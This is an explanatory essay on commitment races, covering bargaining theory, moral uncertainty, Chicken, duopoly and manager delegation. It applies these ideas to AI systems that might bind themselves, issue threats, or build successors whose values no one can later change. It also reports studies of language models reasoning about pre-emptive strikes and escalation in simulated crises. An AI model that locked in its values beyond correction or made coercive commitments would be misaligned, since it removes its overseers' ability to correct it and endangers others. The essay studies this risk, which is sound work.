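# Commitment races and the pressure on morally uncertain agents to fix their values early

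## What commitments, moral uncertainty and reflection are

In a commitment race, each of several agents gains by committing before the others, although all would do better if everyone waited and learned more. An agent is anything that makes choices in pursuit of some end, such as a person, a firm, a government or an AI system. An agent commits by removing or penalising some of its own later options, so that others can rely on what it will do. An agent whose rivals might commit first has a reason to hurry, but if it is still unsure what is right, it also has a reason to wait. Which reason is stronger, and can the pressure to commit early extend to the agent's values?

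The basic idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short memoir from 1993, he recalled that he came up with it in graduate school while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the founding book of game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice. This led to his paper *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), about tactics whose essence is "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice".

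Half a century later, the idea reached people who think about software that can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, retold a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. A driver who reads faces very well offers him a lift in return for $100 on arrival. A perfectly selfish passenger would have no motive to pay once in town, so the driver, who sees this, leaves him in the desert. Yudkowsky remarked that an agent able to modify itself, and expecting to meet such drivers, would soon turn itself into the kind of agent that pays. He had no general theory for cases in which each side's choice depends on how the other's choice depends on its own. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, traced the discussion back to 2009 and argued that such agents would commit sooner, and knowing less, than is good for them. He said he held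 his claims weakly.

### Commitment and credibility

Schelling's central example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, the seller knows this, and the buyer would like to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would pay more rather than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so he will refuse. A seller who would rather have $16,000 than no sale then has to accept $16,000.

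A commitment is credible when the other side has good grounds to believe that the agent will act on it. The buyer's bet is credible because it changes what he would do and the seller can check that it does. The tactic fails if either condition is missing. The seller might find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. If the seller never hears of the bet, the buyer has limited his own options for no gain.

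Commitments can also protect against threats. A robber has little to gain from threatening a bank manager if the vault has a time lock, because she can't open it before the set time.

Timing matters when both sides can bind themselves. Schelling imagined a culture in which a spoken oath is absolutely binding. When a buyer and seller bargain there, the first to make a firm offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse it. But if they bargain by letter, and each oath binds once signed, both may sign before either has read the other's letter. If their terms conflict, there is no sale, even though many prices would have suited them both.

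People find it hard to make themselves unable to change their minds. An AI might find it much easier because, as Kokotajlo points out, it could alter its own code. An AI bargaining over shared computing time, for example, could delete the part of its program that could accept less than 60 per cent, then let the other side read the result. Or it could build a successor (a later version of itself, or a new agent that acts in its place) with instructions that the other side can inspect and nobody can change. Schelling also described a human version of this, in which a buyer's agent has a board that has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. It is less obvious that an AI could prove what it had done. Showing a rival some code is weak evidence if the rival cannot tell whether that code is actually running, or whether a second copy could overrule it.

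### Moral uncertainty

Moral uncertainty means having some confidence in each of several moral theories without being certain of any. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, introduce it with the example of Alice, who has £20. She knows the money could buy her a pleasant meal out, or four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She doesn't know whether she is obliged to give the money away, because she doesn't know how much she owes to distant strangers, and she couldn't find that out by learning more about bed nets.

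A credence is a degree of confidence, written as a number between zero and one. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given moral theory. An option's expected choiceworthiness is the sum of its choiceworthiness on each theory multiplied by the agent's credence in that theory.

In one of the book's examples, the director of a foundation is choosing where to send $10 million. A malaria charity could use the money to provide 100,000 QALYs (quality-adjusted life years, each an extra year of very good life for one person). Campaigns against battery cages could use it to keep 380 million hens out of cages for about a year each. The director is 99 per cent sure that keeping hens out of cages has no moral value. She gives 1 per cent probability to the view that each hen's year out of a cage is worth a hundredth of a QALY.

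| Theory | Credence | Malaria grant | Hen grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better conditions for hens have no value | 99% | 100,000 | 0 |
| A cage-free year for one hen is worth 1/100 of a QALY | 1% | 100,000 | 3,800,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 100,000 | 38,000 |

On these numbers she should fund the malaria charity. The hen theory still affects the calculation far more than its 1 per cent probability would suggest, because so much is at stake if it is true.

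Maximising expected choiceworthiness is one rule among several. It needs theories that give quantities in a common unit, which the example gets by stipulating that a QALY is worth the same on both theories. The result depends heavily on that stipulation, because a theory on which animals matter as much as humans can either raise the value of animals or lower the value of humans. MacAskill and colleagues regard both versions as legitimate, but the version that lowers the value of humans has much less at stake, so it barely affects the total. Where theories give quantities but no common unit, the book recommends variance voting, which rescales the theories so that their values are equally spread out before the agent averages them. For theories that only rank the options, it recommends the Borda rule, which scores an option by its place in each ranking and weights the scores by credence.

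### What waiting is worth

The value of moral information is how much better an agent expects to choose with it than without it. Suppose the director can find out for certain which theory is true before she pays out. There is a 99 per cent chance that she learns the malaria grant is the better choice and gains nothing. There is a 1 per cent chance that she learns the hens are the better choice, switches, and does 3.7 million QALYs' worth more good. On average the answer is worth 1 per cent of 3.7 million, or 37,000 QALYs. At $100 per QALY, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for it, on top of the $10 million she has to give away.

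Real moral inquiry doesn't deliver certainty, so the figure depends on how reliable the inquiry is. If the balance of philosophical argument favours the right answer 90 per cent of the time, the inquiry is worth about 23,000 QALYs. At 75 per cent, it is worth about 3,000. At 70 per cent, it is worth nothing, because she would be too doubtful to switch even if the inquiry favoured the hens.

Information of this kind has value only if it might change what the agent does, and a commitment removes that possibility. Once the foundation has irrevocably signed over its $10 million, further reading about hens has no value for this grant. The loss from committing early is as much as 37,000 QALYs here, and zero for an agent whose choice no argument would have changed. A large enough benefit from committing first could outweigh that loss.

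Waiting has drawbacks even without a rival. MacAskill and colleagues describe a student, Sophie, who must choose between a legal career that would help her family and charity work that would save strangers' lives. Given her credences, learning for certain how to weigh the two would be worth a little over sixteen years of a forty-year career. She could probably learn most of what she needs in far less time, and if she studied ethics for too long, she would start to lose the chance to pursue either career.

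Reflection is the thinking and learning, from new experiences as well as arguments, by which an agent would revise its moral views. It is less clear what reflection is meant to find. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last in a series of forum posts against moral realism (roughly, the view that moral questions have answers independent of anyone's attitudes), describes the goal as "idealized values", meaning what a person would value if perfectly wise and informed. On this account, there may be no single set of values to find. The same person might reflect twice and reach different values, depending on the order of the arguments or who else was around. If so, waiting is worth less than the hen example suggests, because that example has a true answer to discover.

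The post also says that staying open-minded isn't always best, because reflection has to end in convictions at some point and some people can reasonably form them early. But it adds that reflection can fail when someone impulsively decides to lock in some values and be done with it. A commitment race would give agents another motive to do this.

### Actions, demands and values

How much an agent loses by committing early depends on what it fixes. When the director wires $10 million to the malaria charity, she fixes an action. She can't get the money back, but she can still use whatever she learns about hens in the meantime to set next year's budget.

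The house buyer fixed a bargaining demand, meaning the worst terms he will accept. His bet leaves him free to change his mind about how to live in the house or anything else he cares about. Likewise, the AI that insists on 60 per cent of the computing time can spend its share on whatever it later concludes is worth doing. A demand can end in disaster if the other side has fixed an incompatible one, but otherwise it doesn't stop the agent from thinking about ethics and acting on its conclusions.

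Fixing values means making one's own goals, or a successor's, impossible to change through further reflection. The foundation would do this by writing into an unalterable charter that the welfare of hens counts for nothing. If it then gives away $10 million a year for twenty years on the same terms, it forgoes the value of the information each time, for a total of 740,000 QALYs, compared with the 37,000 put at risk by the single grant. An AI would do the equivalent by creating a successor whose goals no later argument could change, and that successor might act for much longer than twenty years.

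An agent that is in a hurry to commit to a demand has no obvious reason to hurry to fix its values too. Schelling considered a similar case. If the buyer wants the house because it is near his business, he could move the business so that the house is worth only $16,000 to him. He would get his price, but he would lose his reason for wanting the house and be no better off than if he had paid the full $20,000. The bet gets him the same price without removing that reason.

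But demands are sometimes tied to values. Schelling noticed that a bare number is hard to defend (why $2.07½ an hour and not $2.02¼?), so negotiators tend to rest their demands on a principle, which puts the principle at stake too. Continued reflection can also make a demand less credible. If reflecting next month might persuade the AI that 40 per cent is fair, its rival has good reason to hold out until then. The AI could remove that reason by locking in the demand alone, provided that no later change in its values could undo the lock. If it cannot build such a lock, or cannot prove to the rival that it has, the remaining way to make the demand credible is to stop reflecting on the values behind it.

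## Two drivers in a game of Chicken: why the first to commit wins

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each must either swerve or dare (drive straight on). Each would most like to dare while the other swerves, and both lose most if neither swerves. The table gives the payoffs for two drivers, Ana and Ben, with Ana's first. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) uses the same payoffs, except that it allows any loss between 0 and −1 when both swerve, while the table uses −0.5.

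| | Ben swerves | Ben dares |
|---|---|---|
| Ana swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Ana dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Ana expects Ben to swerve, she does best to dare, and if she expects him to dare, she does best to swerve. The same goes for Ben. So there are two outcomes in which neither driver would gain by changing only their own choice, one where Ana wins and one where Ben does. The payoffs don't determine which one occurs.

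### Throwing out the steering wheel

Ana can win by pulling off her steering wheel and throwing it out of the window where Ben can see. She can no longer swerve, so Ben has to choose between losing 1 and losing 10. He swerves, and Ana gets 0, the best payoff in the game. This works for the same reason as the house buyer's bet. Ben could have done the same to her just as easily, so whoever commits first wins.

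Throwing out her wheel is safe for Ana only if Ben can still steer. Suppose there is a probability q that he has already thrown out his own wheel and Ana didn't see. If he has, they crash and she loses 10. If he hasn't, he sees her wheel go and swerves, and she loses nothing. So if she commits, she loses 10q on average. If she yields, she loses 1, because Ben will drive straight, either because he has already committed or because he can take advantage of her yielding. Committing is therefore better when q is below 1/10. If q is 5 per cent, she loses only 0.5 on average by committing. If q is 20 per cent, she loses 2 on average, so she should yield.

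Macé and colleagues derive the same threshold for an opponent who dares whatever Ana does, which has the same consequences for her. In general, the threshold is the loss from yielding divided by the loss from a crash. If Ana would lose 1 by yielding and 100 in a crash, she should commit only when q is below 1 per cent. If she would lose 5 by yielding and 10 in a crash, she should commit even when q is 49 per cent. An agent that would lose a lot by yielding can therefore have good reason to take risks that look reckless from outside.

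Now suppose Ben does the same calculation. Each driver puts q at 5 per cent, works out that committing is better than yielding, and throws out the wheel before seeing what the other has done. They crash, and each loses 10. Their arithmetic was correct, but their estimate of q was wrong because the other driver was reasoning in the same way.

The drivers could not easily avoid this by realising that they think alike. If both conclude that they should commit, q is 100 per cent and each should yield, but if both conclude that they should yield, q is zero and each should commit. They could instead each commit at random, just often enough that the other gains nothing by committing more or less. If two uncommitted drivers would both swerve, that means committing one time in 19, and they would crash about once in 361 meetings. So drivers who judge each other accurately rarely crash in this game.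 The danger comes mostly from drivers who underestimate how ready the other is to commit, and they are more likely to do that if they commit before learning much.

Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, explains a related mistake. Suppose Ana thinks Ben understands her so well that he already expects whatever she is going to do. She might reason that if she is going to dare, he expects it and will swerve, so she should dare. Gibbard compares this to someone who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and will get the money only if he names the right total. He never gets sums wrong, so if he is going to answer $130, the total is $130. It would still be silly to answer $130 in order to get more money, because his answer doesn't change the total. Similarly, Ana can change what Ben expects by throwing out the wheel in front of him, but not by privately deciding to dare.

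### Kokotajlo's argument

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo extends this reasoning from drivers to any agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such agents don't care how their options came about. Someone might refuse to pay a blackmailer on principle, but these agents would compare the consequences of paying with those of refusing.

Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards. They make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless doing so would invite too many more. For example, a schoolchild who expects a bully to return tomorrow may do better to keep the lunch money today. But the agent gives in if the stakes are high enough, or if a reputation for giving in matters little enough.

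An agent that learns of another's commitment will therefore adapt its own choice to it. Ben swerves because Ana has thrown out her steering wheel, even though she did it purely to make him swerve. So each agent wants its own commitment in place before the other chooses. Each will weigh this against its reasons to wait, but the agent that commits first gets all of the advantage, while both are harmed if they crash. As a result, each tends to commit sooner than would be best for both if they could agree on a time.

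Kokotajlo compares the commitment race to the centipede game. Two players take turns, and each can either pass or take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game. Suppose the pot starts at $4, doubles with each pass, and always splits three to one in favour of whoever takes it. The first player can take $3 and leave $1. If each player passes once, she can take $12 and leave $4, so both would be better off. But once she passes, her opponent can take $6 and leave her $2, which is less than the $3 she could have had. On the last turn it pays to take, so it also pays to take on the turn before, and so on back to the start. Passing stands for learning more, and taking stands for committing. The race is worse in one respect, because two agents can both commit and crash, whereas only one player can take the pot.

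Some evidence suggests that language models reason backwards like this. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played a repeated security dilemma, a game in which what one side does for its own safety threatens the other. When the game had a known end, conflict broke out every time. When the models didn't know how long it would last, they sometimes argued for striking first as a precaution and sometimes for trying to keep the peace. Striking first is different from committing, so the result supports only part of Kokotajlo's argument.

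### What "first" means

Kokotajlo warns that "first" and "later" don't refer to clock time, because each agent learns about the other in its own order and gives in to whatever commitments it knows about when it chooses. If Ben threw out his wheel an hour ago but Ana doesn't know, his commitment can't influence her. But if she can predict that he will throw it out tomorrow, that future commitment already influences her, and she may yield today.

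Macé and colleagues describe a version of Chicken that makes this clearer. Ben moves first, and Ana sees his move before she chooses, but Ben can perfectly predict how she would respond. He dares if she would swerve in response, and swerves if she would dare regardless. Ana therefore wins if she would dare regardless, even though she moves last, because Ben takes her plan into account before he moves. This works only if she is updateless, meaning that she would stick to her plan even after seeing Ben dare, when swerving would be better for her.

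On this account, learning about a rival can be a disadvantage. Once Ana works out that Ben has committed, she has to yield. If she had committed before thinking about him, he might have found out and yielded instead. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is greatest when agents can observe each other's thinking, because they can't bluff and are constantly tempted to commit before thinking further.

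Even agents that can read each other's programs may not be able to tell what the other will do. Gibbard imagines two robots playing *ampeh*, a Ghanaian children's game in which both players jump and land on one foot. One player tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid this. Even though each robot can see the other's whole program, at least one must fail to predict the other in time. Otherwise one would always match and the other would always avoid a match, which can't both happen. In Chicken, by contrast, two very simple drivers could predict each other. But if two complicated agents are each trying to respond to the other, at least one may have to act before it has worked out what the other will do.

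### Why it might be worse among AIs

Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo gives several reasons why they might be more common among AIs. He thinks an AI could make far more drastic commitments than a person can, such as a promise to punish a single offence for ever, and could more easily convince others that it meant what it said. Some AIs might be harder to retaliate against than any human. An AI might also worry less about its reputation, if its threats were devastating enough or if it didn't expect to meet other powerful agents who would take advantage of weakness.

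He adds that people do make brutal threats and get into costly fights, especially where there is no authority to stop them. He wants AIs to be less prone to this than people are, though it isn't a reason to think they would be worse. He also gives an example of how being bad at commitment can protect people. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and things would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to it.

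The claim about convincing others seems the least secure of these reasons, because it may be hard to prove which program is running. But people may also hand commitments to machines because a machine is harder to persuade to back down. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey that lists commitment races among its risks, points out that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. Its example is Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union built to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer order one. It made retaliation more believable, but would have left little chance of calling off a launch that began by mistake.

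Language models already reason explicitly about commitment. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises, found such reasoning in 85 per cent of Claude's games, 71 per cent of Gemini's and 62 per cent of GPT-5.2's. But the study doesn't show them racing to bind themselves. GPT-5.2 backed down so often that its passivity became credible. At middling levels of escalation, Claude exceeded its own signals 70 per cent of the time. A player that wanted its rival to rely on its word would be unlikely to do this.

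### Objections to the argument

An agent that can bind itself risks more from a bad commitment than a person who can break an oath, so it might be far more hesitant to commit. In Chicken, if keeping her options open is worth 0.5 to Ana for other reasons, she should commit only when q is below 1/20. If it is worth 1 or more, she should never commit. Kokotajlo replies that he had already allowed for this. He claims that agents commit sooner than would be best for them all, and hesitant agents might still do that. But the more an agent values keeping its options open, the less often it has reason to race.

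Knowledge helps in a commitment race, because an agent that is better at predicting the results of its commitments can choose good ones at less risk. Kokotajlo accepts this, but he doesn't think knowledge always brings power. Suppose Ben knows almost nothing and commits to getting his way or crashing. If Ana cares only about consequences and knows enough to see this coming, she will yield because of what she knows.

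Ana could protect herself by wearing a blindfold. If Ben knows about it, he gains nothing by throwing out his wheel. But the blindfold is also a kind of commitment, because it binds her to act on what she already believes. If Ben doesn't learn of it in time, they may still crash.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a forum post about artificial superintelligence, develops this idea, arguing that there is no need to hurry. An agent needs to choose its commitment before it examines its rival's, but it can take a very long time to choose, so long as it doesn't become too complicated for the rival to understand. Within days the author had doubts, because an agent might not be able to think the matter through without accidentally imagining its rival accurately enough for the rival's threats to influence it.

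The author then found what might be a fatal flaw. Suppose Ana resolves never to yield, except to drivers who committed without any idea that she would make this exception. The exception saves her from some crashes and doesn't seem to encourage anyone to commit, because it applies only to drivers who didn't know about it. But if everyone reasons like this, drivers who commit in ignorance win, so committing early is an advantage after all.

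A capable AI might see the trap and avoid it, for example by refusing to give in to threats. This would deter a rival only if the rival knew about it before committing, so an AI has the same reason to commit early to resisting threats as to making them. Kokotajlo also points out that an AI might make its commitments while it is still young, before it is wise enough to see the problem. He hopes that an AI foolish enough to fall for this argument would fall for plenty of other arguments for acting before it is too late, and so would be too foolish to hurt anyone, but he wouldn't count on it.

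A crash also doesn't prove that anyone was foolish. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) distinguishes choices that turn out badly from choices that were bad given what the agent knew. If Ana had good grounds for putting q at 5 per cent, she was right to commit, even if she then crashed. Greater intelligence would help Ana and Ben find ways to cooperate, but it would also help each of them find ways to get more for themselves. DiGiovanni still expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he thinks the usual arguments for this are weak.

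Kokotajlo has since come to doubt that any simple decision rule solves the problem, though he hasn't given up hope of one. He suspects that, among many different agents that keep learning about each other and changing themselves, the messy judgement of many ordinary people would do better than any formal rule decision theorists have proposed. He is still fairly optimistic, because bullies gain less when more agents resist exploitation, and because he expects AIs to handle these situations better than people do on the whole. But he considers the risk too high to ignore.

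He suggests that an AI could go on thinking about most things while putting off detailed thought about what hostile agents might commit to. This would suit an AI that is unsure about ethics, because it could learn more about how much animals matter, for example, without learning anything about its rivals that might force it to yield. But it would have to be able to keep the two subjects apart, and its rivals might still commit in the meantime.

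## Two firms that choose their output before or after learning demand

A driver who waits in a game of Chicken can learn only what the other driver has done. A firm that waits to choose its output can also learn how much its customers want, and it gives up that information if it commits early. Economists have worked out when committing early is still worthwhile in a duopoly, a market with two sellers.

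Suppose two firms make the same product. The margin on each unit (its price minus the cost of making it) is 12 minus the firms' total output. Each firm earns the most by making half of what is left of the 12 after subtracting the other's output. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4, because 4 is half of the 8 that the other leaves. The margin is then 4, so each firm earns 16.

A firm that can commit to its output first does better. It knows that its rival will make half of what it leaves, so it can get the rival to make less by making more itself. Its best choice is 6. The rival then makes 3, the margin is 3, and the first firm earns 18 while the rival earns 9. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described this advantage in 1934, and economists call the firm that moves first a Stackelberg leader.

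The leader must be unable to go back on its choice. Once the rival has settled on 3, the leader would rather cut its output to 4.5 and earn 20.25. A rival that expected this would make more than 3. If both firms commit to 6 at the same moment, the equivalent of a crash, the margin is zero and neither earns anything.

### Uncertain demand

Now suppose the 12 is an average, and the actual value is 12 + d or 12 − d with equal chance. A firm that commits early has to choose its output before it learns which. It still does best to make 6 and still earns 18 on average, because its gains when demand is high cancel its losses when demand is low. If both firms wait until they learn demand, each earns 16 + d²/9 on average. They gain the extra d²/9 by making more when demand is high and less when it is low.

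| Average earnings of a firm that… | d = 0 | d = 3 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| commits to 6 while the other waits | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| waits while the other commits to 6 | 9 | 11.25 | 15.25 |
| waits, as the other does | 16 | 17 | 18.78 |
| commits to 4, as the other does | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| commits to 6, as the other does | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When d is 3, a firm whose rival is waiting prefers to commit, because it earns 18 by committing and 17 by waiting. If the rival has already committed to 6, the firm waits and earns 11.25, since committing too would earn it at most 9, from an output of 3. One firm therefore leads, the other follows, and each wants to be the leader. With an even chance of either role, a firm would expect to earn about 14.6, which is less than the 17 it would earn if both waited.

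When d is 5, the 12 becomes either 17 or 7. Two firms that wait earn 32.11 each in the first case and 5.44 each in the second, an average of 18.78, so neither gains by committing to 6. Committing stops being profitable relative to waiting when d²/9 reaches 2, where d is about 4.24, or 35 per cent of average demand.

Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, studied this trade-off for markets with straight-line demand, like this one, assuming that a firm that commits early cannot adjust its output later. According to Ruble's summary in *The scaling up of capacity in duopoly under uncertainty* (2016), they found that the leader prefers to commit only if the uncertainty is not too large. In Ruble's own example, the firms are unsure about their costs instead of demand, and his formulas put the switch at the same 35 per cent.

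The result depends heavily on the assumption that a firm cannot adjust its output after committing. Ruble also discusses a variant, due to Giovanni Maggi, in which the leader can commit to some output early and add more later. Committing to some output then pays however large the uncertainty, provided that the market doesn't disappear in the bad case. When d is 5, for example, the leader could commit to 3.5, which is what it would choose if it already knew that demand would be low. If demand is low, it earns 6.13, compared with 5.44 if it had waited. If demand is high, it expands and earns 32.11, the same as if it had waited. It averages 19.12, which is more than it would average by waiting or by committing to 6. But its rival may also commit to 3.5, and if demand is then low, neither earns anything.

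### Committing early in self-defence

Firms often commit to the date of an investment before they commit to its size. Dewit and Leahy (2006), in *Investment timing under uncertainty in oligopoly*, give the example of titanium dioxide plants, which typically take at least four years to go from decision to production. A firm that starts building early can still change its plans after seeing a rival start. Kerr-McGee once revealed its plans before Du Pont had finished expanding, and Du Pont had to revise its own. Dewit and Leahy call such early commitment defensive, because the firm mainly wants to avoid becoming the follower.

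In their model, firms invest to lower their costs, but the same result holds with the numbers used here. Suppose each firm first chooses whether to go early or wait, and sees the other's choice before either sets its output. If both go early, each produces 4 and earns 16. When d is 3, going early is better whatever the other firm does, so both go early, although each would have earned 17 if both had waited.

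When d is 5, a firm does best to wait if its rival waits. But if its rival goes early, waiting earns it only 15.25, so it goes early too. The two firms could therefore both wait and earn 18.78 each, or both go early and earn 16 each, and neither would gain by changing its choice alone. The threshold of 4.24 therefore applies only if each firm expects the other to wait. A firm that expects its rival to go early will wait only if d is above about 5.29.

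### Giving a manager a different goal

An owner can also gain an advantage by hiring a manager who wants something other than profit. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, describes a firm deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market. If it enters, the monopolist loses less by making room for it than by fighting. A manager who cared only about profit would make room, so the newcomer would enter. A manager known to enjoy a fight would keep the newcomer out, and the owner would make more profit.

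In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) studied owners who base their managers' pay partly on profit and partly on sales revenue. Suppose each unit costs 12 to make and sells at 24 minus total output, which gives the same margins as before. One owner gives profit three-quarters of the weight and revenue one-quarter. Costs aren't subtracted from revenue, so her manager acts as if each unit cost only 9. The rival's manager, who is still paid on profit alone, knows this and produces less. The first firm produces 6 units and the second produces 3, so the owners earn 18 and 9, the same as if the first firm had committed to its output.

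The rival's owner can do the same. When each owner has chosen the best weights given the other's choice, both put one-fifth of the weight on revenue. Each manager produces 4.8, and each owner earns 11.52, less than the 16 they earned when both managers pursued profit. If one owner alone went back to rewarding only profit, her manager would produce 3.2 and she would earn even less, 10.24. Customers benefit because total output rises from 8 to 9.6 and the price falls.

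This is the closest formal result to fixing a successor's values for the sake of advantage. Each owner deliberately creates an agent with the wrong goals because those goals change how the rival behaves. Once both owners have done this, neither has an advantage, and their agents still have the wrong goals.

When managers learn demand before choosing their outputs, uncertainty about demand doesn't discourage owners from distorting their managers' goals, because a manager with a distorted goal can use that knowledge as well as any other. If one owner distorts her manager's goal, she averages 18 + d²/9, compared with 16 + d²/9 if neither does, so she gains 2 however large d is, as long as both firms keep producing. The threshold of 4.24 no longer applies, because it came from having to choose output before learning demand. Likewise, if an agent's successor could keep learning about the world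 after its values were fixed, the agent would lose one of the main reasons for waiting to fix them.

Fershtman and Judd found that some kinds of uncertainty restrain owners. If the two firms' costs vary independently and the owners must write the contracts before learning those costs, they distort their managers' goals less. The distortion also shrinks towards zero as the number of competing firms grows.

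Changing managers' goals can help both firms. Suppose the firms sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. If one raises its price, the other finds it worthwhile to raise its own. Each owner then discourages her manager from chasing sales. Prices rise, and both firms earn more than if their managers had pursued profit alone, at customers' expense. Whether competition pushes owners towards more aggressive goals therefore depends on how rivals respond.

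Brady (2025), in *Sales or Profits*, doubts that firms work like this, because managers usually set a firm's objectives with board oversight, and because a goal that mixes sales and profit in fixed proportions is hard to put into practice. Both objections would be weaker for an AI that could write its successor's goals directly.

### When the rival can't be sure what the first firm did

Like the house buyer's bet, a change in a manager's pay influences a rival only if the rival knows about it or at least has reason to expect it. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that secret contracts cannot work as commitments under certain standard conditions, including that everyone knows the owner and manager have the same preferences about income and effort. He also found that such contracts may work when those conditions do not hold.

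Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, proved that even a slight chance of the follower misreading the leader's move can also destroy the advantage of moving first. Suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's output that is right 99 per cent of the time, and is certain that the leader will make 6. The follower will treat any other figure as an error and make 3 regardless. But then the leader can make 4.5 and earn 20.25, so the follower shouldn't have been certain. If each firm has to settle on one definite plan, the only stable outcome is for both to make 4, as if neither had moved first.

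According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the follower has to pay even a little to see the leader's move, then in many standard games the leader again does no better than if its move were invisible. This is because a follower who is sure what it would see has no reason to pay. The result could matter to an AI whose rival would have to spend time and computing power checking the AI's code.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. If the leader occasionally fails to commit, the follower has a reason to take the reports seriously. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, work through a simple game with one large output and one small one. When 1 per cent of reports are wrong, the leader commits to the large output 99 per cent of the time. A report of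 the small output is then as likely to be wrong as right, and the follower responds to it by giving way about half the time, just often enough to leave the leader indifferent between its two options. The leader keeps almost all of its advantage.

This works even with fairly poor reports. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, calculated that Bagwell's example has a stable outcome with a high chance of commitment as long as reports are right at least three-quarters of the time. But the outcome without commitment is also stable, so something else has to determine which one occurs. Van Damme and Hurkens offered a theory of rational choice that selects the outcome favouring the leader. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compared several models of how players might learn, and only one always led to that outcome. In the others, the leader could lose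 its advantage, and typically did.

Huck and Müller had students, mostly economics undergraduates, play the game for small sums, with a new partner each round. With 1 per cent of reports wrong, 13 of 20 first movers committed in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10 per cent wrong, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a separate ten-round session with the same error rate, it rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. Second movers mostly believed the reports, and first movers learned to take advantage of this. In the games with unreliable reports, second movers saw a report of the large output 212 times and refused to give way only 16 times.

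So among people, a first mover seems to keep most of its advantage even when there is a little doubt about what it has done. The outcome between two very capable reasoners is less certain. In Bagwell's argument, commitment loses its value because the follower reasons too well to be swayed by a surprising report, and *The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that imperfect rationality restores that value. Cleverer agents might therefore have less to gain from racing to commit, unless they were also much better at proving what they had done.

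### From demand to moral questions

Both firms know that they will learn demand if they wait, and they know when. An agent that is unsure about ethics may never learn the answer, and it has no date by which to expect one. If the firms had only an even chance of learning demand before they had to choose their outputs, waiting would be worth half as much, and two waiting firms would go on waiting only if d were above 6, instead of 4.24. If they had no chance of learning demand, they would lose nothing by committing early, just as the foundation's director loses nothing when moral inquiry is too unreliable to change her choice.

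The firms also learn the same thing, the level of demand, and it is useful to both. Rasmusen and Yoon point out that a firm that enters a new market early may reveal its private knowledge that the market is profitable, which they count as a reason to delay. An AI that committed on moral grounds might also reveal what it had concluded. But a rival would learn about ethics from this only if it respected the first AI's judgement, and two AIs that both waited and reflected might still disagree.

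Partial commitment applies better to moral uncertainty. An agent uncertain between two moral theories could commit to whatever it would endorse under both and leave the rest open, much as the leader committed to 3.5 and kept the option to expand. How much this achieves depends on how much the theories overlap. If one theory rejects everything the other recommends, the agent has nothing it can safely commit to.

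The comparison with managers is weakest on the most important point, which is who controls the gains. The owner in Fershtman and Judd's model gives her manager a different goal only as a tactic, and at the end of the year she keeps the profit and spends it as she likes. An AI that permanently fixes its successor's values may give the successor control of the gains as well as the decisions. It would then be more like Schelling's buyer, who moves his business to get a better price. Whether fixing the values is worthwhile depends on how likely they are to be wrong, and on how much good the gains would do if they were.

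## An AI unsure between two moral theories: when fixing values early pays

A small model, made up for this report along with its numbers, can show how the risk of fixing the wrong values trades off against the risk of fixing them too late.

An AI has confidence 0.6 in moral theory A and 0.4 in theory B, and it wants to do whatever the true theory recommends. It is competing with a rival for some resources. Whoever commits first gets 0.8 of them, and the other gets 0.2. A unit of resources is worth 1 if the AI uses it as the true theory recommends. Resources that the AI uses any other way, or that the rival gets, are worth nothing.

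If the AI commits now, demanding 0.8 and fixing its values on A, the commitment is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Fixing its values on B would be worth 0.32, and a compromise that always spent 60 per cent on A and 40 per cent on B would be worth about 0.42.

Alternatively, the AI can reflect before committing. Suppose reflection always finds the true theory, but there is a chance r that the rival commits before the AI has finished reflecting. The AI then gets 0.2 with probability r and 0.8 otherwise, and uses all of it well, so waiting is worth 0.8 − 0.6r. This is more than 0.48 when r is below about 0.53. If reflection finds the truth only 90 per cent of the time, waiting is worth nine-tenths as much, and the threshold falls to about 0.44. If reflection finds the truth only 60 per cent of the time, the AI would do just as well by committing to A immediately.

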